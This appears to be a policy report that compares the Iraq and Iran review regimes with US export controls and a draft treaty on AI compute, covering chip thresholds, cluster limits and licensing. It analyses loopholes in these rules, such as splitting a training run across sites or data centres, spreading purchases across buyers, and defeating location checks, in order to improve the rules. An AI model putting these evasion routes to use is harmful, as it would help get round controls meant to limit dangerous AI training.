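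Under the official definition, which the Mexican logistics company Gomsa (2026) reproduces, a chip that can work at several bit lengths gets the highest of its scores. The speed must be for dense matrices, so the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros. Nvidia's brochures often give the speed with skipping, which is twice as high, so a supplier who relied on a brochure could calculate a score above 31,000 for the H200.

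Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Limiting it stops designers from avoiding a TPP limit by making small, efficient chips for the buyer to combine. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need to be at least 676 square millimetres to stay below a density of 5.92, and chips that large are expensive to make.

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory, in gigabytes a second. The draft treaty mostly uses a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the TPP of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022.

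| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20. That is about right for arithmetic speed, but the H200's memory is only 20 per cent faster, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, but memory bandwidth often matters more when a finished model writes an answer, because it has to read its weights from memory over and over. Scher and colleagues recognise that memory matters but rank it below arithmetic speed, which makes sense for a treaty about large training runs. A rule about the use of AI would also need a bandwidth limit.

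The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has such a limit, but its definition leaves a gap. If a chip reaches remote memory through its interconnect (the links that join it to other chips), the supplier can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which applicants must report but the rule does not cap. Officials review each application individually, so they could still refuse a licence for such a design.

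### Where to set the limit

The first US limit, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure equivalent to TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes a second, and later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but it did not need a licence because its links were too slow to meet the second condition. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in the draft treaty.

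In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Lighter controls applied to a lower tier, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Nvidia also made the RTX 4090D, a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, with a TPP of about 4,700, down from about 5,285.

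The US government then stopped relying on published figures alone. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, but it relented that summer. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a 25 per cent payment, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The January 2026 rule put this into effect. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second still need a licence, but BIS considers each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

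| Date | Main limit | Chips just below it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 and 600 GB/s between chips | A800 and H800, at 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; lower tier from 2,400 or a density of 3.2 | H20, at 2,368 and 2.9; RTX 4090D, at about 4,700 |
| January 2026 | Individual review below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s |
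| November 2026 | Total TPP of 12,000,000 supplied by a data centre | Not applicable |

The January limits look as if officials drew them around existing products. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit. One advantage is that nobody can design a new chip to fit the limit, because it applies only to chips already on sale in the United States. But such a limit reflects what sellers have in stock, and there is no sign that anyone worked out what a Chinese developer could do with a TPP of 20,900 that it couldn't do with 10,000. The 25 per cent payment makes the limit look even more like a commercial bargain. The releases of Russian and Chinese contracts in 2001 and 2002 suggest that such bargains are a common hazard when one government can both block and permit a trade.

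There is no clear evidence that suppliers to Iraq designed goods to fall below a limit. The strong evidence for this comes from AI chips, where Nvidia responded to the first two sets of limits within months by designing chips that fell below them. If the 2022 rule had joined its two tests with "or" instead of "and", it would have covered the H800 from the start. The Council made the same mistake with low-bed trailers, which escaped review if they failed even one of several tests.

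### How to add up small units

The draft treaty covers any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that 16 H100s have. Chips count as a group if they meet any one of three tests:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

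Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100 chips as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because small groups of chips are hard to find.

The US data-centre rule of November 2026 has a much higher limit. It applies when a data centre supplies Chinese or other embargoed companies with a total TPP of more than 12,000,000. This total includes "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

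A third method, from the January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced, added up each buyer's purchases. Under one exception, a buyer could receive chips with a total TPP of up to 26,900,000 per calendar year from all exporters combined, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment with a TPP of 3,200,000 or more, or about 200 H100s, according to a summary on JD Supra.

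| | Draft treaty | US data-centre rule | US small-order exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds up | Chips in one place or working together | Computing from one data centre or linked ones | One buyer's purchases in a year |
| Limit in TPP | 253,184 | 12,000,000 | 26,900,000 |
| Limit in H100s | 16 | 758 | 1,700 |
| Time to reach 10^24 operations at the limit | 2 years | 15 days | 7 days |

(The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do.)

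These limits are so far apart because they have different purposes. The draft treaty would stop everyone from training large models, while the US rules are meant to slow particular countries without losing too many sales.

How well would they deal with training spread over several places? Suppose someone puts 16 H100s in each of ten flats and connects them by home internet at 1 gigabit a second. Ordinary training would be far too slow, because the chips exchange results after every step. But with a method such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023), each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only every few hundred steps. For a model with 20 billion weights, an update might be 40 gigabytes, which takes about five minutes to send. The ten flats could reach 10^24 operations in about 73 days, or somewhat longer allowing for lost efficiency.

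The third test in the draft treaty covers the ten flats because their chips work together, but finding them is a problem. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The memory limit helps a little, because training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could hold a copy of a model with at most 80 billion weights. The best models are probably larger, although a developer could split one between sites, which would require more communication.

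The US rule has a weakness even at large scale. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five data centres with different owners. Each centre supplies a TPP of about 11 million, which is below the limit, but the 3,500 chips together could perform 10^25 operations in about a month. The sites would count as linked only if the company's own training software made them a "unified whole". Even then, each owner might know only about its own 700 chips.

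Adding up chips by buyer avoids the question of where the chips are and how they connect, but it depends on knowing who the buyer is. Iraq often bought through trading companies in neighbouring countries, and a buyer of AI chips could presumably do the same with ten new companies. A drafter should therefore use more than one method, so that a buyer has to hide both its ownership of the chips and the connections between them.

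The January 2026 rule also limits total exports to a country. For each chip model, the combined TPP exported to China and Macau must not exceed half the combined TPP that US customers have received. If US customers had received two million H200s, China and Macau could together receive up to one million. This is a quota, like those for atropine, but it is based on American sales rather than an estimate of Chinese civilian needs.

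### Games, science and phones

Read literally, the draft treaty covers some ordinary buildings. A block of flats in which 48 residents each own an RTX 4090 would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. So would an office with just over 900 recent phones, assuming that each phone's AI processor performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 280. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor could use. If that counts as accelerator memory, three in one office, which would cost about $30,000 in total, would exceed the memory limit.

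Scher and colleagues describe their definitions as first guesses, and they clearly do not want to inspect blocks of flats. The simplest fix for phones is to exclude chips below a minimum size from every total. This weakens security little, because training a model on tens of thousands of phones would be very awkward.

Gaming cards are harder to exempt because some are good AI chips. The US rules of October 2023 were more lenient towards chips that makers did not design or market for data centres. They required notice to the government for a small number of fast gaming chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Marketing is a weak test, because a buyer can put a card marketed for gaming in a server. The Council faced this problem in December 2002, when it deleted exemptions that depended on a product's stated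 purpose. By analogy, an exemption for gaming cards should depend on speed, memory and quantity.

A similar technical test for scientific computers would exempt at least one that can train large AI models. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers and AI does not, so a drafter might exempt computers that are no more than four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. The H100 would not qualify, because it is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits, but Frontier, a US government supercomputer, would. Its 37,000 or so AMD chips have the combined TPP of more than 14,000 H100s, and researchers have used it to train large language models.

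A better solution is to keep scientific computers on the list and make approval easy. The draft treaty allows special permission for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, with oversight where the training runs are large. The November 2026 rule instead exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that people see online. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat, which may be true of the software. But the same chips could train a language model the following week, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on the checks on how a data centre uses them.

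### How to update the limits

Better chips call for higher limits, as they did under CTP, but better algorithms call for lower ones. The TPP of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose from 4,992 for the A100 (2020) to 15,824 for the H100 (2022) and about 36,000 for the B200 (2024). Two standard servers with eight H100s each just fit within the draft treaty's limit, but one server with eight B200s exceeds it.

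Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. The pace may be faster now. Even at the 2024 estimate, a training run of 10^24 operations would after three years match one that took about 2.3 × 10^25 at the start. To keep banning the same level of capability, the draft treaty would have to lower its threshold from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22, close to the level where monitoring begins.

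Separate limits would let the retail exemption rise with the market while the limit on clusters stays fixed or falls. This distinction mattered less for the Iraq list, which mostly controlled well-understood weapons technology.

The other question is who can change a limit, and how quickly. BIS can do it in a day, since US law exempts export controls from the usual notice and public comment, but this speed made the rules unpredictable for buyers of the H20 and H200 in 2025. In the draft treaty, the head of a technical body can make urgent changes immediately, but they lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, agrees to keep them. Either country could therefore undo an emergency reduction by withholding its agreement, even if the danger remained. The treaty could instead keep the change until both countries agreed to reverse it, but they might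 then hesitate to give the technical body this power.

An AI list might be able to borrow its technical entries from the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the Iraq list did. Wassenaar's members can still agree on changes. Its current *Control Lists* include amendments from December 2025, and the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions technological change as one of the reasons for them. But changes need consensus, and Russia is still a member. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the supplier groups made in 2024, and Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports that Russia has repeatedly vetoed adding new technologies. In November 2025 the EU stopped waiting and, for the first time, added items beyond those the supplier groups had agreed, according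 to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025).

Wassenaar's measure for computers is also a poor fit for AI. Its members agreed on the measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), in December 2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). APP excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, whose list follows Wassenaar's, controls computers above 70 weighted teraflops. A server with eight Nvidia H200s scores at least 160, so this entry covers it. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s is much faster for AI, but the entry doesn't cover it because Nvidia removed most of the chips' 64-bit arithmetic, which leaves the server with a score of at most 9.

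A drafter today would do better to start from the US definition of TPP, which chip companies already use. But China and Russia did not help write it, so it lacks the prior agreement that made the Wassenaar entries easier to defend in 2002.

### A sample entry

The entry below combines these choices. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column shows whether each clause is based on evidence about AI or on an inference from Iraq.

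| Clause | Text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips | A chip needs review if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its memory bandwidth is 2,000 GB/s or more. | AI: the H800 and H20 |
| 2. Clusters | A group of chips with a total TPP above 250,000 needs review if one party owns, rents or controls them, or if they work on the same training run, at any distance and link speed. | AI: the draft treaty and US rules. Iraq: orders split into small packages |
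| 3. Phones | Chips with a TPP below 1,000 do not count under clause 2. | AI: the draft treaty's effect on ordinary buildings |
| 4. Games | Clause 1 does not cover graphics cards on retail sale with a TPP below 8,000 and no more than 32 GB of memory, up to ten per buyer per year. They still count under clause 2. | AI: US rules on gaming chips. Iraq: quotas and deleted exemptions |
| 5. Science | A scientific computer needs review, but the reviewer presumes approval if its operator declares its work and accepts checks. | AI: the draft treaty's special permissions |
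| 6. Measurement | TPP is the highest figure at any bit length, for dense matrices, including any circuits that a user could switch back on. | AI: the US definition, with the last condition added |
| 7. Revision | Officials reset the figures in clause 4 every year. Members vote on every other change separately. | AI: chip and algorithmic progress. Iraq: the 38 amendments in one vote |

Three products show how the entry works.

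| Product | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Needs review under the second half of clause 1 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 24 GB | 5,285 | About 1,000 GB/s | Exempt under clause 4, up to ten cards |
| Recent phone | 280 | Under 100 GB/s | Not covered, and never counts towards a cluster |

The main limits of 2023 did not cover the H20, but this definition does because of its memory bandwidth. The gamers in the block of flats are not covered, because no one party controls their cards and they are not training a model together. A company that collected 48 of the same cards would need review.

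Nvidia could respond with a chip that has a TPP of 4,700 and a memory bandwidth of 1,900 gigabytes a second. An order for up to 53 of them would need no review, but a 54th would put the buyer over the cluster limit. A gaming card with a TPP of 7,900 would be more attractive to someone evading the rule. Ten buyers could each take ten cards, for a combined TPP of 790,000, equivalent to about 50 H100s. The entry covers those hundred cards if they are used for the same training run, but a data sheet wouldn't show that, and shops rarely check who else is buying.

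## Reviewing transfers of compute: who decides, how fast and with what checks

Once governments have defined controlled compute, someone has to apply the definition to actual orders. Two later systems add to the evidence from Iraq. One reviewed nuclear-related sales to Iran from January 2016 until UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and by the end of 2022 it had received only 52 applications. The other is US licensing of AI chips, under which officials approved 879,868 chips for China on 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

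The Iran channel came out of the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A state needed the Security Council's approval before its companies could sell Iran most goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, the source of the nuclear section of the Goods Review List. It also needed approval for any other product it thought could help Iran break the deal.

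### Who classifies and who decides

For Iraq, inspectors decided whether a product was on the list, and governments decided whether Iraq could buy a listed one. In the procurement channel for Iran, governments did both. According to the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), the exporting state sent the Council a proposal, preferably naming the list entry, and the working group reviewed it. Its members were Iran, the buyer, and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. The IAEA saw only the proposals for Iran's nuclear programme and had no vote.

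Any member could block a proposal. Two members could then appeal to the Joint Commission, which supervised the deal, but the Commission decided by consensus, so an appeal succeeded only if the objector gave way. Despite the risk of deadlock, the Council approved 37 of the 52 proposals and refused only five, while the other ten were withdrawn, according to the *Fourteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Mythen, 2022). In Iraq, the 661 Committee had approved only 21 of the 179 contracts with listed items by April 2003. The comparison makes the Iran channel look more permissive than it was, because exporting states screened proposals before sending them and may have withdrawn some to avoid a refusal. It still shows that a group with a unanimity rule can approve most of a small number of requests.

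In the United States, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies handle both the technical review and the decision on whether to allow a transfer. The technical review is easy for chips. According to BIS, the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires an independent laboratory to test a sample from every shipment to China, whereas UNMOVIC had only paperwork to review.

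The political part of the review is slower. Exporters told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that applications for China seemed to sit at the last stage until leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave guidance, according to its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Even the rules can come from outside BIS. The White House's National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the November 2026 rule on data centres, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

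A compute agreement could safely leave classification to technical staff, because chips of the same model are nearly identical and testing a sample reveals much about the rest. The parties would have to agree on who tests the chips. The January rule accepts only laboratories that are headquartered in the United States and free of Chinese control, a condition Beijing would be very unlikely to accept in an agreement that bound both countries. Each side could instead name a laboratory, and both laboratories could test the same samples. Governments would probably keep the power to approve large orders, as they did for Iraq and Iran.

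### When a deadline passes

| | Iraq, 2002–03 | Iran, 2016–25 | US chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 10 working days for the inspectors, 10 for the 661 Committee | 20 working days for the working group, or 30 if a member asked; 5 for the Council | 90 calendar days |
| If nobody acts | Approved | Working group recommends approval after 30 working days | No automatic approval |
| Time taken | Inspectors averaged 3.8 working days | 50 calendar days on average | Over 180 days on average at 56 per cent of firms surveyed |

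Under the Iran channel's rules, which the Joint Commission (2016) adopted as the deal took effect, silence counted as consent, but only after the longer period of 30 working days. Fifty calendar days is about 36 working days, close to the total of 35 when the Council's five are added. This suggests that members often used the extra time.

US law requires BIS to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president. It took 38 days on average in 2023. By early 2026, only 22 per cent of the firms in the CSIS survey reported averages within the legal limit, and a third reported more than 300 days. CSIS collected just 31 usable responses, through trade associations, so unhappy firms were probably more likely to answer. But Tom's Hardware also wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 GPUs were reportedly caught in the Commerce Department's worst export backlog in 30 years, which it blamed on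 staff cuts.

For an exporter, this is much like the old holds on sales to Iraq. Some firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to find out where their applications stood.

Approval by default worked for Iraq because the inspectors reviewed applications fast enough that it was rarely needed. If BIS had been required to approve every application still pending at day 90, many chips could have gone to China without a proper review, and a government can't easily get chips back. Refusal by default has the opposite problem, since an official could stop a sale by not acting on the application.

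A compute agreement could let small orders through if nobody acted by the deadline, but require an explicit decision on large ones. If reviewers missed the deadline on a large order, the case would go to a higher body and the delay would go on a public record. This looks workable because large orders are few. The 21 American approvals averaged about 42,000 chips each. If these were all H200s, the average order was more than 2,600 times the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. Reviewers can reasonably spend several weeks on an order that large.

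### Missing data and trade secrets

Iraq's suppliers had up to 180 days to answer a question, and many applications were held up waiting for answers. The Iran channel was stricter, as the working group would probably reject an incomplete proposal, although the exporting state could correct and resubmit it. Similarly, under the January 2026 rule, BIS presumes refusal if the exporter doesn't supply or promise the required certificates. Rejecting incomplete applications keeps stalled ones out of the queue, but it is harder on small exporters because they make more mistakes.

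Technical data should be much less of a problem for chips than for valves. A few companies make nearly all the leading chips, and they could register each chip model's specifications once. An order for 64 H200s would then need no further technical description.

The missing facts would be about the customer. The January rule requires the exporter to describe the site's security and list remote users with links to China, Russia or six other places, but the exporter has to get most of this information from the buyer. It would make more sense to put the duty on the data centre's operator, because the operator knows the answers and inspectors can visit its site.

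Chip specifications are mostly public, so trade secrets matter less than they did for Iraq's suppliers. A government would instead want to hide how many chips it has and where they are, because a rival could use that information to judge its strength or choose targets. The Iran channel kept all proposals confidential and published little beyond totals, so outsiders cannot tell what the five refused products were.

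US licensing was nearly as opaque until 19 November 2026, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal powers to publish the records for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips there. According to *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both as companies with alleged military links. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) adds that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible smuggling fronts.

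Voters and allied governments had good reason to want these facts. An agreement could call for publishing the number of chips requested, approved and delivered for each country, and for disclosing the addresses only to inspectors.

### Clearing goods and buyers in advance

The 661 Committee eventually let OIP approve 5,888 basic products without involving the inspectors. The Iran channel exempted some goods based on their purpose. Equipment for light-water reactors, which are poorly suited to making bomb material, needed only a notice to the Council. In the second half of 2022, the Council received eight of these notices and no new proposals.

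The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply for approved status, so exporters would not need a licence for each shipment. Approving buyers suits AI chips better than listing harmless products, because an H200 may run a hospital's software in one data centre and train a dangerous model in another.

An approved operator can rent its chips to somebody else the following week. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule is meant to prevent this by covering changes of use after delivery, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. The rule also includes a form of pre-clearance by nationality, because it requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

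No other government would sign an agreement that trusted only American companies. A fairer version would clear any operator that accepted inspections. The clearance would cover named sites for a fixed period, and the operator would lose it if it failed to report its large customers.

### Checks after delivery

UN observers in Iraq checked some goods after delivery, but the Iraqi government restricted their work. Under the Iran channel, the exporting state had to secure a right to verify where and how Iran used the goods. The two governments negotiated the details, and the Joint Commission could lend experts. The exporting state was therefore responsible for checking goods it had just sold, and it had little incentive to find a problem.

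Checks on chip transfers have to detect deliberate smuggling. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for more than 300 clusters at the draft treaty's limit. The network's workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The facts of a much larger case are still unclear. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

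Chips are far easier to hide than the missile engines that Iraq imported illegally, but an inspector can query them over a network. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location.

One method uses timing to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the server waits for the reply. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

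A slow response proves nothing, since networks are often slow, and a chip without a connection doesn't respond. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also respond from a computer near the server. The method would therefore be most useful for choosing which sites to inspect first. Inspectors would still have to count the chips, and a customer on another continent may be using a chip that is in the right place.

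### How far the comparison with Iraq holds

A supplier to Iraq that avoided the review could not collect from the escrow account. Chip buyers pay suppliers directly, which makes review harder to enforce. The January rule partly makes up for this by requiring the laboratory test to take place in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the country first and, Covington explains, would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff. This means US customs sees every lawful shipment, but not later resales.

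Having few makers makes review much easier. A review body could count leading AI chips as they left the factory, which nobody could have done with the world's valves. The number of buyers makes review harder, mainly because a company can hide behind subsidiaries, whereas everything in Oil-for-Food had one final customer. The workload is a smaller problem, since BIS expected its January rule to bring only about 100 extra applications a year, and just four Chinese companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips.

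Domestic production makes import review harder, because a country that makes its own chips can do without the reviewer's approval. Huawei planned to ship 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. American approvals are also a poor guide to what China received. The published records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A compute agreement would have to count chips at the factory, whether Huawei or Nvidia designed them, and record transfers within a country as well as exports.

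Remote access also makes compute harder to review than Iraq's imports were. A pump had to be in Iraq to clean water in Baghdad, but a developer can train a model on chips that never enter its country. The agreement would need to cover large rental contracts, and inspectors would need records of who used the chips.

The most serious difference between the Goods Review List and a compute agreement is that the United States and China would be the largest buyers of compute and would have to accept review themselves. Under the Goods Review List, the permanent members of the Security Council judged Iraq's purchases and sold it goods, but were never buyers.

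Iran's seat on the working group shows that a buyer can help review its own purchases. But the channel also depended on the great powers staying in the deal. The United States left in May 2018. The other members kept meeting, 99 times in all by May 2025, but had nothing to review in the last six months of that period, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). The total number of proposals had reached 52 by late 2020 (UN Security Council, 2020) and was the same two years later.

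The deal's negotiators had anticipated a veto. Under resolution 2231, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025. China, Iran and Russia called the step "legally and procedurally flawed", according to the UN Security Council (2025). The rule got around the Chinese and Russian vetoes but did not secure the two countries' cooperation. In 2026 Russia told the Council that it and China had blocked the Council's programme of work for March and opposed an agreement on a report of the revived sanctions committee, according to a United Nations transcript.

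Requiring the United States and China to approve each of the other's compute purchases therefore looks like a poor basis for an agreement between them. If Washington refused a Chinese order, Beijing would have good reason to refuse the next American one. The two could instead agree on a ceiling for each country, let each distribute chips within it, and have inspectors from both sides check the totals. Case-by-case review would then apply mainly to clusters above an agreed size and exports to other countries.
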